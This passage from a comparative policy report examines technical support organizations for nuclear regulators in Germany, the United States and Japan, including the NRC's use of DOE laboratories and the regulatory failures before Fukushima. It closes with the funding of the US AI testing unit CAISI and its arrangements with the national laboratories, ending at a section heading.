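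GRS expects less demand for safety assessments of German reactors and more for advice on decommissioning, waste disposal and preserving expertise. Its project hours fell by 2.5 percent between 2021 and 2023 and by 8 percent over the next two years. GRS had reduced its staff in stages to prepare for the €6 million cut, and in 2025 it had slightly more work than its staff had hours for. The closures therefore seem to have affected GRS mainly through the federal budget rather than through a shortage of work.

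Foreign work has not filled the gap. GRS reports growing demand from abroad, and its *Profil 2025* (2025) lists the British and Swiss regulators among the authorities GRS supports. But foreign clients' share of revenue fell from 10.9 percent in 2020, by the figures in GRS's *Geschäftsbericht 2024* (2025), to 6.6 percent in 2025. GRS's own rules also keep it out of countries that have not yet made a final decision on nuclear power.

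The government keeps reactor expertise mainly for international reasons. Gerrit Niehaus, then the environment ministry's director general for nuclear safety, told Nuclear Engineering International after an IAEA review in 2023 that Germany would go on helping to improve nuclear safety worldwide, whatever happened at home. GRS makes the same argument, on the grounds that an accident abroad could contaminate Germany, that treaties still oblige the country to take part in international safety reviews, and that other governments will listen to German experts only if those experts know current reactor technology.

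GRS's recent work supports this argument, although GRS also benefits from it. France plans several reactors of a new design, the EPR2, and GRS compared it with the older EPR. It found that the EPR2 drops some features that the EPR had adopted under German influence. The EPR2 has a single containment building instead of a double one, and fewer parallel safety systems, which rules out maintaining them while the reactor runs. GRS also found improvements, including more varied cooling and emergency power supplies. Without engineers who can make such a comparison, the ministry would have to rely on what the French authorities and the manufacturer told it. GRS also joins the ministry, BASE and several state authorities in the regular talks with ASNR, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *52nd meeting of the French-German commission on safety issues in nuclear installations*.

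The domestic reason is that Germany has no repository yet for its spent fuel, which will stay in storage casks for much longer than originally planned. Knowledge of running reactors doesn't automatically carry over to storage. GRS led a comparison in which ten organizations from seven countries calculated how fuel tubes slowly deform as they cool in storage. Most came close to the measurements, but two predicted far too little deformation because they had used models tuned to conditions inside a running reactor. GRS had to extend its own fuel code to handle storage.

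GRS ranks the loss of know-how first among its risks. After the nuclear phase-out, Germany may offer fewer careers and university courses in nuclear safety, so the company expects to compete internationally for young specialists. It also warns that further cuts to its research grants could force it to eliminate many jobs. The environment ministry plans to keep the current cut in place in the coming years.

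## United States: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates about 95 operating power reactors, more than any other country has. It has its own research office and also pays outside laboratories and firms for technical work. The most important of these are the national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), the federal department that promotes nuclear power.

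The Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research is the part of the NRC that best fits the IAEA's description of an internal TSO. According to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal year 2027, published in April 2026, the office supplies independent expertise for regulatory judgments, looks for safety problems before they become serious and supports the writing of technical standards. Separate offices license and inspect plants. The NRC's reactor research includes work on earthquakes, fires, ageing materials, fuel, digital controls and human error, and much of it depends on people and equipment that the NRC doesn't have.

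### Why the laboratories belong to another department

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission to separate the two jobs. The NRC took over licensing and regulation, along with research to confirm what licence applicants submit. The laboratories went to a new energy research agency, which became part of DOE in 1977.

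The act let the NRC use the national laboratories, although it had not inherited them. The NRC and DOE agreed on terms for this work in 1978 and last updated them in 1998. Those terms still applied when the NRC revised its procedures in 2017. Companies, universities or non-profit organizations run nearly all of DOE's 17 national laboratories under contract. So although Congress separated the NRC from the agency that promotes nuclear power, the NRC still buys expertise from that agency's laboratories.

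### What the laboratories provide

Some of the laboratories' most useful products are computer programs. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico develops MELCOR for the NRC. The program simulates accidents severe enough to melt the fuel, from the loss of cooling water to the escape of radioactive material from the strong containment structure around the reactor.

Idaho National Laboratory maintains SAPHIRE, a program that calculates how likely an accident that damages a reactor's core is. An analyst enters the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could cause such an accident, with a probability for each failure or error. If an inspector finds that a backup pump had been broken for a month, NRC staff can mark the pump as failed in their model of the plant and see how much the risk rose. That helps them decide how seriously to treat the finding.

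After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC used such calculations in ruling on a dispute over whether about 30 boiling-water reactors needed filters on the vents that relieve pressure inside the containment. Its staff used MELCOR to simulate accidents with and without a filter, and with and without water added to cool the molten fuel. A filter alone might do little, because molten fuel could burn through the containment wall and let radioactive material escape without passing through the vent. Adding water made this less likely.

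The staff then used another Sandia program, MACCS, to estimate the radiation doses and economic damage from each simulated release. The accidents were so improbable that the expected savings didn't cover the cost of filters. In November 2012 the staff recommended filters anyway, partly because the containments were a weak last barrier and the estimates were uncertain. The calculations couldn't settle how much weight to give a weak barrier when the estimated risk is low, and the commissioners disagreed with the staff. In 2013 they ordered vents that would keep working in a severe accident, but asked for more analysis of filters, and in 2015 they decided not to require them.

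Federal contracting rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for federal employees. A 1998 law defines this work to include decisions that bind the government, such as authorizations and orders, but normally not gathering information or giving advice. A laboratory can therefore run simulations and recommend whether to grant a licence, but it can't grant one.

### From a question to a report

Management Directive 11.7 of the NRC (2017) sets out how the agency orders work from DOE laboratories. An order goes through roughly these steps:

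1. An NRC office with a technical question nominates an employee to manage the project. This person, the contracting officer's representative, needs relevant technical expertise as well as training in contracts.
2. The representative finds out who could do the work. The candidates include the NRC's own staff, commercial firms, DOE laboratories and Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit organization in Texas. Choosing a DOE laboratory requires a written justification, based on grounds such as rare skills, special equipment or urgency.
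3. The representative writes a statement of work, which defines what the laboratory has to do, and estimates the cost independently.
4. The laboratory sends a proposal with its price. It also discloses similar work for other clients, usually going back five years and including work it plans to do.
5. A contracting officer signs the agreement. This can cover a single project or set general terms for a series of task orders.
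6. The laboratory does the work, and the representative gives technical direction and checks progress and bills.
7. The laboratory delivers its results, and the NRC office has to analyse and evaluate them before staff use them in a decision.

The NRC can limit its commitment by releasing money in stages. In one agreement, the NRC set a ceiling of $500,000 but initially committed only $150,000. Once that ran out, the laboratory could stop work, and it did any further work at its own financial risk. The NRC's *Monthly Letter Status Report Instructions* require the laboratory to report by the 20th of each month, even for a task order on which it did no work. If the work goes badly, the contracting officer can halt or end it.

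The NRC publishes many of the final reports in a series for contractors' work, with a notice that the views are not necessarily the agency's own. Readers can therefore distinguish the laboratory's conclusions from the NRC's decisions.

These steps cover most of what the IAEA expects of an intelligent customer. Before writing the statement of work, the representative may meet laboratory staff to learn about new technology, methods and equipment. This is sensible when the subject is unfamiliar, but a representative who knows little may end up ordering whatever the laboratory is best at providing. Under the directive, representatives should keep a level of independence when they write the statement, which they can do only if they know enough to disagree with the laboratory.

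Some laboratory work is also much closer to a licensing decision than research is. Under an umbrella agreement that began in 1997 and was still active in 2009, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory carried out environmental reviews of applications to renew reactor licences. These reviews resemble the file reviews that IRSN did for the French regulator, but the NRC bought them by the task from a laboratory that was not dedicated to regulatory support.

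### How much outside work the NRC buys

The NRC spent $983.3 million in fiscal year 2025 and used 2,809 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff. It requested $892.3 million and 2,606 FTE for fiscal year 2027. US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole NRC | $983.3m; 2,809 FTE | $971.5m; 2,802 FTE | $892.3m; 2,606 FTE |
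| Research on operating reactors | $45.0m; 114 FTE | $42.6m; 99 FTE | $36.0m; 88 FTE |
| Research on new reactors | $20.4m; 49 FTE | $19.1m; 57 FTE | $14.7m; 46 FTE |

These amounts combine salaries, travel and contract support, which pays for outside work. The staff figures allow a rough estimate of contract spending. The request includes $9.2 million and 40 FTE for reactor operator licensing examinations, or about $231,000 per FTE, most of which is probably staff costs. At the same rate, the 134 FTE in reactor research would cost about $31 million, leaving roughly $20 million of the $50.7 million for laboratories, firms and other purchases.

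The same calculation for the whole agency leaves about $290 million. This is an upper limit on contract support rather than an estimate of technical help, because the money also pays for buildings, computers, guards and travel.

The share that goes to DOE laboratories is harder to determine. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) counted 186 active agreements in July 2009, worth about $365 million over several years, so annual spending was much lower. The research office had 119, worth $151 million. The office then reviewing new reactors had only 11, but they were worth $147 million. Counting only research agreements would therefore have missed much of the laboratories' support for the NRC.

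Funding for reactor research would fall by about 18 percent from the 2026 budget to the 2027 request, more than twice the rate of the agency's overall budget. The cuts to research on new reactors affect computer modelling, fusion, digital controls, cybersecurity, microreactors and designs that isolate a plant from earthquakes. The NRC says it is cutting research because the commissioners wanted a narrower programme and money has to move from preparation to licensing. It expects to review seven construction permit applications for advanced reactors under just one of its sets of rules, and the request would raise funding for licensing new reactors from $42.8 million to $46.1 million.

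Some of this shift makes sense, since preparatory research should shrink as applications arrive. But reviewing an unfamiliar design may raise questions that nobody anticipated. With less money for its own tests and models, the NRC would have to rely more on evidence from the applicant or from DOE.

The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of this. Fees would cover $756 million of the 2027 budget request, and annual fees, rather than charges for individual reviews, pay for most research. As with TÜV reviews in Germany, the industry provides the money but the regulator chooses the experts. Taxpayers instead fund the preparation of rules and methods for advanced reactors.

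### When a laboratory also works for developers

DOE helps companies develop reactors, and its laboratories do some of the work. The staff who best understand a new reactor may therefore have helped design or test it. The NRC's directive gives several hypothetical examples of the conflicts of interest that can result. In one, the NRC asks a laboratory to review an accident simulation program that the same laboratory wrote. In another, a laboratory reviews the control systems of a reactor design for which it has sought NRC approval.

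The first example also applies to programs written for the regulator. Sandia developed MELCOR for the NRC, so it is an obvious place to ask how the program works but a poor choice for an independent judgment on whether it is right.

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who proposes to work for the NRC, including a DOE laboratory, to disclose actual and potential conflicts of interest. The conflict clause in the NRC's agreements also applies to a laboratory's subcontractors. NRC staff are supposed to check the disclosure against other sources, such as publications, the laboratory's website and colleagues who work on the same design.

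If the NRC finds a conflict, it can ask the laboratory to give up the other work or transfer it to another site. It can also move its own project to a different laboratory, or stop work until the conflict is resolved. When only the conflicted laboratory can do work that is vital to the NRC, the agency's executive director may grant a waiver. The directive limits waivers to "extraordinary circumstances". A request must explain which alternatives the staff considered and how the staff would limit the conflict, for example by having an independent expert review the results. The NRC then publishes the justification unless the law or the agency's disclosure rules prevent it.

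For the 2010 audit, the inspector general's team drew a random sample of 37 laboratory agreements to test how well the agency followed its rules. The files for 35 of them addressed conflicts of interest, and six of those files identified a potential conflict. The managers handled all six correctly, obtaining a waiver in three cases.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC was complying with the law. That is reassuring about procedure but is weak evidence about bias, because the auditors examined paperwork rather than the laboratories' technical conclusions. Three waivers in 37 files seems like a lot for a measure meant to be extraordinary, although the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely.

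The same audit found that 20 of 38 justifications for choosing a DOE laboratory over a commercial firm were weak or inadequate, which may have made waivers look more necessary than they were. Some were based on the claim that a laboratory had unique abilities, when other organizations probably had them too. The auditors described 18 types of laboratory work to executives of one private research organization, who were confident that it could do 12 of them.

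The executives had an interest in saying so, and the inspector general acknowledged that their confidence was not proof. But the case for a waiver depends on there being no alternatives, and an agency that hasn't looked for any is in a poor position to claim that. The audit did not establish whether any of the waivers were based on a mistaken belief that there were no alternatives.

The NRC accepted the findings. In January 2012 it revised the directive to make offices consider commercial sources and record what they found, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General closed that recommendation. Under the 2017 version, a contracting officer must also approve every justification, and offices should not give a laboratory follow-on work just because it did the previous phase, without checking for commercial alternatives. But the 2017 version also lets an office choose a laboratory because the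 work supports a capability that the country must maintain for a national emergency, a reason unrelated to the NRC's own needs.

A laboratory's disclosures are only as reliable as its own records. In May 2026 DOE's inspector general reported that Pacific Northwest had not always obtained the required conflict-of-interest disclosures from its consultants, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Inspector General seeks better monitoring of Pacific Northwest Lab consultants* (2026). The finding does not show that any NRC project was affected, but it suggests that the NRC should not rely on a laboratory's declaration alone.

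These rules deal with conflicts between particular projects but can do little about the laboratories' general dependence on DOE, which oversees them and provides most of their money. A laboratory may have no contract with the company under review and still be reluctant to criticize a type of reactor that DOE is trying to promote. Hiring several laboratories doesn't remove this incentive, because they all answer to DOE. The NRC's own research staff and private contractors therefore matter even when a national laboratory could do the work.

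### Reusing DOE and Defense Department work

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. The administration wanted final decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The order also called for a faster route for reactor designs DOE or the Defense Department had already tested and shown to work safely. The NRC was to focus its review of these designs on risks new to commercial use instead of revisiting those the departments had already addressed.

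The NRC proposed a rule on the subject on 2 April 2026, received 136 different comments and announced the final version on 22 October. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a reposted NRC announcement, describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants may support their case with analyses, test data and other information from the two departments' demonstration reactors. They must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences in design, location or hazards that could affect safety.

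Test data from a DOE project may be easier for the NRC to reuse than a DOE authorization. If a project measures how a new fuel behaves at high temperature, the result may be just as useful for a commercial reactor, and repeating the experiment could waste years. An authorization, however, includes a judgment that the reactor is safe enough for a particular purpose and place, such as a small plant running briefly on a remote government site. A larger version that runs for decades near a town may need more protection even if the physics is the same.

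The final rule covers both kinds of material. In its summary, the NRC describes using earlier DOE and Defense Department authorizations directly in its reviews, as an additional way for applicants to show that their designs perform the necessary safety functions. The requirement to identify differences should catch the problem of the larger plant if the applicant recognizes the differences and the NRC's reviewers can spot any omissions.

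Before the rule was final, senators at a hearing on the 2027 budget pressed the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, on how the agency was guarding against the risks of faster reviews, especially ones that used the departments' data. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Nieh promised a rigorous review with no "rubber-stamping" and told Senator Alex Padilla that the process would not skip steps. The NRC would not repeat DOE's fuel tests, but would examine the data and see how they met its requirements.

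Nieh's position is reasonable but incomplete. A confirmatory analysis doesn't normally require the regulator to repeat every experiment, and DOE funding doesn't make good data worse. But Nieh did not directly answer the question of how the NRC would judge whether the data were valid. Judging validity is the harder part, because a reviewer has to know how the laboratory ran the test, what it left out and whether the result still holds in a different reactor.

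The rule could also make the laboratories' conflicts of interest more common. Suppose a DOE laboratory helps a company test a demonstration reactor, and the company then submits the results to the NRC. The same laboratory may be the obvious choice to review them. Under the IAEA's approach, the laboratory could not review its own analysis, and under the NRC's directive such a review would clearly be a case of impaired objectivity. The NRC would need another reviewer, and there may be few for an unusual design.

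Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) notes that Trump's orders had already drawn criticism for reducing the NRC's independence. The rule keeps the 1974 split, since the NRC still issues the licence, but it gives more weight to the judgment of a department that wants the reactors built, which is one of the things Congress had tried to avoid.

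The agency has to apply the rule while the agency itself is changing. On 4 February 2026 it announced a reorganization meant to combine functions and speed up decisions. It now has an Office of Advanced Reactors to handle advanced designs, which previously fell to the office that oversees existing plants. In July it proposed a further 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

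Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Many who left were senior staff and subject experts. The net loss of 451 is more than twice the 196 full-time-equivalent positions that the 2027 request would cut from the previous year's budget, although the periods differ. With more contract money, the NRC could pay contractors to do some of the departed employees' analysis, but its own staff would still have to recognize when a DOE test doesn't apply to a commercial plant.

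## Japan: a support organization before and after Fukushima

When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, Japan had both a regulator and a technical support organization. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The support organization, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), was a separate public body that did inspections and technical analysis. The flooding knocked out cooling pumps and backup power, three reactor cores were badly damaged, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. By the end of 2014, Japan had abolished both NISA and JNES and moved their work into a new regulator.

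### NISA and JNES

JNES began work in October 2003, according to the House of Representatives Environment Committee's *衆議院環境委員会速記録（議事速報）* (2013), a record of the debate on closing it. It had some standing abroad. In October 2010, less than five months before the Fukushima accident, it organized an IAEA conference in Tokyo on the role of technical support organizations, with 229 participants and observers from 46 countries. The IAEA's *Challenges Faced by Technical and Scientific Support Organizations in Enhancing Nuclear Safety* (2011) records that NISA and JNES both gave opening addresses.

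A cabinet order gave METI 163 nuclear safety inspectors and the education ministry another 59, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *経済産業省の原子力保安検査官の資格要件に関する規定*. These numbers cover only the inspectors, not the people who reviewed safety cases or anyone at JNES.

Managers in the Japanese civil service have to change posts every two or three years, which is a short time to learn how to judge an analysis of a reactor accident. Because NISA belonged to METI, a manager's next post could be outside nuclear safety, and NISA would then lose that experience. NISA was therefore poorly placed to be an intelligent customer for JNES's work.

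The obvious place to get a second opinion was the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body that wrote safety guidelines. But an article from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) says the commission had a poor grasp of important safety issues and failed to give NISA clear directions. The people best able to find a mistake by JNES may well have worked for the power companies.

### What NISA knew about the tsunami risk

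In July 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Power companies estimated tsunami heights using a method that assumed no such earthquake would happen there. After the government revised its seismic guide in September 2006, NISA told the companies to check their existing plants against it, including for very unlikely tsunamis.

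Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of an independent inquiry ten years after the accident, uses court records to reconstruct what the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did next. In spring 2008 a contractor applied the 2002 warning to Fukushima Daiichi and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, while the site was only 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall, but in July a senior manager decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research and keep the old assumption in the meantime. The engineers' group manager saw this as "buying time". In 2009 the company also turned down the engineers' proposal for a team to work on countermeasures.

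Three years before the accident, a company contractor produced the crucial tsunami estimate from a warning the government itself had published. Checking a company's tsunami assumption against such a warning is an obvious job for a support organization.

NISA could see the danger without the exact number. The main evidence is *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The Japanese parliament created the commission, known as NAIIC, and its investigators interviewed 1,167 people. The report found that from 2006 both NISA and TEPCO understood that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that one higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions.

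TEPCO similarly delayed its check against the new seismic guide. It had promised its final report by June 2009 but internally postponed it to January 2016. The longer Japanese version of NAIIC's report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, describes this delay. NISA and TEPCO both knew that the plant needed reinforcement to meet the guide. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had done none of that work on reactors 1 to 3, and NISA had tacitly accepted the delay.

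### JNES's part in the failure

In its conclusions, NAIIC blamed NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission, METI and TEPCO. The conclusions mention JNES only once, for an analysis of the accident suggesting that a small leak of cooling water might have occurred. NAIIC cited this analysis to challenge TEPCO's position that the earthquake had not damaged important safety equipment. So JNES could produce a result that was awkward for TEPCO, at least after the accident.

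JNES copied an inspection manual from one supplied by Global Nuclear Fuel Japan, a fuel rod maker that JNES was responsible for inspecting. The *Mainichi*, a Japanese newspaper, used information requests to obtain documents that showed this.

The documented case involves a fuel supplier. It does not show that power companies wrote JNES's inspections, as is sometimes inferred, or that JNES approved defective fuel. A manufacturer knows its product well, so its manual is a sensible place for an inspector to start. But an inspector who copies the manual will probably miss anything the manufacturer did not think to check.

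In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of alternating-current power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. It had the power companies write the justification. (NAIIC's English summary attributes this to NISA, but the Japanese version names the Nuclear Safety Commission.)

### Why the regulator failed

There is good evidence that Japan's regulators generally lacked expertise. NAIIC found that they had less expertise than the companies they regulated. During the accident, senior officials from NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission could not adequately answer questions from the prime minister's group, which stopped trusting them. But a lack of expertise does not explain the inaction on tsunamis, because NISA already had the knowledge it needed on that subject.

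NAIIC's conclusions give little support to another possible explanation, that JNES had the expertise but NISA couldn't use it. The frequent changes of post make this plausible, but if it were the main cause, one would expect the conclusions to describe warnings from JNES that NISA had misunderstood or ignored, and they describe none. The nearest case involves American expertise. After the attacks of September 2001, the US regulator ordered plants to keep equipment and train staff for a complete loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell the companies. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had told them and TEPCO had acted. But nothing suggests that NISA failed to tell them because the information was too technical.

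The evidence best supports the explanation that NISA lacked independence and the will to act. It belonged to a ministry that wanted the reactors running. Regulators also worried about lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, since a stricter rule could look like an admission that the old one was inadequate. The companies had the same worry and lobbied against new rules through their trade federation. After the accident, NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get evidence from NISA because several requests had gone unanswered.

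These explanations overlap. NAIIC thought the regulators' lack of expertise had helped the industry capture them, which makes sense because officials who depend on a company to explain its reactors will find it hard to overrule that company. More expertise inside NISA might therefore have made it more willing to act against the industry. More analysts at JNES would probably have achieved much less, since NISA was not acting on the risks it already knew about.

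NAIIC's chairman also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. He may be partly right, but TEPCO's civil engineers twice pressed for protection, and their managers overruled them. The incentives that NAIIC documented are a more specific explanation, and a government can change them.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four of the inquiries into the accident and concludes that they mostly agree about weak regulatory oversight and poor preparation, although TEPCO's own report differs on some points. NAIIC used strong language, but the inquiries had different sponsors who distrusted one another, so their agreement makes it less likely that the central finding is an artefact of one commission's views.

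### The new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. The prime minister appoints the five commissioners who lead it, with parliament's consent, and its status is similar to a ministry's. It can license plants, inspect them and set its own priorities without another ministry's approval. Masaya Yasui, in *原子力規制庁の組織文化の目指したもの*, recalls that the founders of its secretariat wanted a staff unlike those of NISA and the ministries that make policy.

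The 2012 law that created the NRA also provided for JNES to be merged into it, which happened in 2014. Japan thus brought its support organization inside the regulator more than a decade before France did, but unlike France, it did so while rebuilding a regulator that had failed.

NAIIC recommended a "no-return rule", applied from the start and without exceptions, under which officials who join the regulator don't go back to the ministries they came from. According to the Cabinet Office, the NRA settled its policy for applying the rule in September 2015, three years after it opened. The NRA founded a training centre in March 2014 and added an internal audit office in April 2016.

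### The IAEA's review in 2016

In January 2016 a team of 19 senior regulators from 17 countries and five IAEA staff members spent nearly two weeks reviewing the NRA. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), they praised the new framework's independence and transparency and how quickly the NRA had turned the lessons of the accident into rules, but they were much less satisfied with the NRA's staffing.

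The NRA then had 920 full-time and 330 part-time staff, more than 80 percent of them with a technical background. The number had risen sharply in two years, mostly because JNES had joined. JNES staff had already been working for the regulator from outside, so comparing the regulator's payroll before and after the merger would greatly overstate how much capacity Japan had gained.

The NRA judged that it did not have enough qualified people. Among other things, it needed more expertise in severe accidents and extreme external events, the two subjects that mattered most at Fukushima. New safety rules had created a large backlog of reviews, and the NRA expected more inspections to follow. The reviewers also noticed that the NRA's descriptions of the skills it needed left out safety culture and human and organizational factors, even though the inquiries had heavily criticized TEPCO's management.

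The job changes continued, but now mostly within the NRA, so nuclear safety was less likely to lose experienced managers. Researchers and inspectors also moved less often than general managers. This was an improvement on NISA. Even so, 16.6 percent of the staff and 7 percent of the technical staff left in 2015, which the reviewers considered high. At a steady 7 percent a year, half of a group of engineers would leave in about ten years.

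JNES's research work went to an NRA department that writes standards and studies subjects such as severe accidents, earthquakes and tsunamis. The IAEA team described this department as an internal TSO. The team also thought that, even after the merger, the NRA's departments worked too much in isolation, with separate divisions and processes for the two main types of reactor. The NRA also could not tell how its staff divided their time between tasks such as inspecting reactors and reviewing applications, so it could not show how much the merger had added to each.

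The NRA still uses outside help. In 2016 its main external support organizations were the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, for nuclear safety research, and the National Institute of Radiological Sciences, for radiation protection. Both belonged to the education ministry. They also ran facilities that the NRA regulated, which gave them a conflict of interest. The atomic energy agency had separated its safety research from its regulated activities to reduce this conflict. The NRA planned to give the agency more research money and to post more of its own staff there for training, which would build expertise but also make the two bodies more dependent on each other.

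An earlier IAEA review, in 2007, had no follow-up, but this time the NRA hosted a follow-up mission in January 2020. It used the results in an action plan on management and safety culture that July, according to the NRA's *原子力安全文化、マネジメントシステム及び人材育成に関する改善の実施状況* (2022). The plan shows that the NRA took the criticism seriously, but not that the shortage of specialists has eased.

### Fabricated earthquake data at Hamaoka

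The Hamaoka plant in central Japan is a better test of what has changed in practice. Chubu Electric Power applied in 2014 and 2015 to have two reactors there reviewed under the new safety rules. In 2023 the NRA broadly accepted the company's figure for the strongest ground motion expected at the site. In February 2025 someone outside the NRA told the regulator that the company had falsified the data.

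The company kept falsifying data after the NRA's secretariat began hearings that May. The fraud affected 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). Newsday reported that the NRA said it was scrapping the review. In July 2026 the NRA was still waiting for an outside committee's report before making its formal decision, but its chairman had signalled that it might reject the reactors.

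NISA let TEPCO's known delays pass for years, whereas the NRA stopped a review while the government wanted more reactors running. That suggests the regulator has become more willing to act. Some critics still doubt the NRA's independence. In January 2026 CNIC, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, complained that the NRA takes staff on secondment from companies it regulates and puts them in its licensing department. In 2016 the NRA told the IAEA's reviewers that recruits from industry may not oversee their former employer. That rule deals with the most direct conflict, but someone who expects to return to the industry may still hesitate to be strict with other companies.

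The Hamaoka fraud is a less encouraging example of the NRA's technical checks. The NRA had its own earthquake specialists, including the department that took over JNES's research, but it learned of the fraud from a tip about a decade after the first application. Specialists can repeat a company's calculation correctly and still get the same wrong answer if the company invented the data. To catch this, they would have to examine the original records or take some measurements themselves. That requires more people, and the NRA was already short of staff in this field in 2016.

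## United States: national laboratories in the testing of AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government unit for testing advanced AI models, evaluates models that companies agree to show it. It can't make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release, so it is more like a technical support organization than a regulator. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, could stop the review when it learned of the fraud at Hamaoka. For some subjects, above all nuclear weapons, CAISI itself needs support from DOE and its national laboratories.

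### A small unit with voluntary agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and put more emphasis on national security and foreign competition. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, but most documents about its work still use the name CAISI. Its current mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, mainly of risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries.

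On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That total seems to include evaluations done after release. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

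The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, has worked out how much money the unit gets and how much its assigned tasks would cost. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds figures from two bills.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | $10m |
| The same year, with its share of a government technology loan | about $15m |
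| House committee bill, June 2026 | $20m |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27m |
| IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | $84m |
| Draft of a broader House bill | $100m |

Staff numbers are harder to find, but CAISI probably has a few dozen people. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought nothing else. Transformer reports that UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Under its 2027 request, the NRC would have 134 full-time equivalents for reactor research alone, even after heavy cuts.

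CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The 2024 memorandum and the taskforce

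The basic arrangement between CAISI and the laboratories is Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, from the summer of 2024. It divides the work roughly like this:

- DOE leads tests for nuclear and radiological threats, both classified and unclassified. It also runs its own chemical and biological tests.
- Commerce leads unclassified tests for other threats, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or escape human control.
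- Commerce negotiates with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments.
- DOE tells Commerce staff about classified results if they have the right clearance and need to know.

Each department pays its own costs. The memorandum transfers no money or staff, commits neither side to spend anything and creates no legal obligations. It runs for five years, but either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

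CAISI can ask the national laboratories for help, but their staff take part at the direction of DOE or its nuclear weapons agency, and CAISI has no contract to enforce if a laboratory is busy. When Commerce wants time on a supercomputer, DOE promises its "best effort within existing processes". The NRC, by contrast, orders work from the same laboratories and pays for it.

The arrangement gives CAISI access to nuclear weapons designers, whom such a small unit could never afford to employ. But it leaves DOE to decide how much testing it does. The laboratories' contribution also doesn't appear in CAISI's budget, so the $15 million understates, by an unknown amount, what the government spends on testing AI models.

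The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce connects CAISI to specialists at the national laboratories and other agencies. CAISI's predecessor set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. DataGuidance lists its subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Ten national laboratories joined at the start, including Pacific Northwest, according to PNNL (2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, by NIST's count. Participants regularly give CAISI feedback, and evaluators from across government can take part in CAISI's tests. This should help CAISI find the right specialist quickly, but membership doesn't guarantee staff time, and nobody has published how many hours the laboratories contribute.

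### Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons

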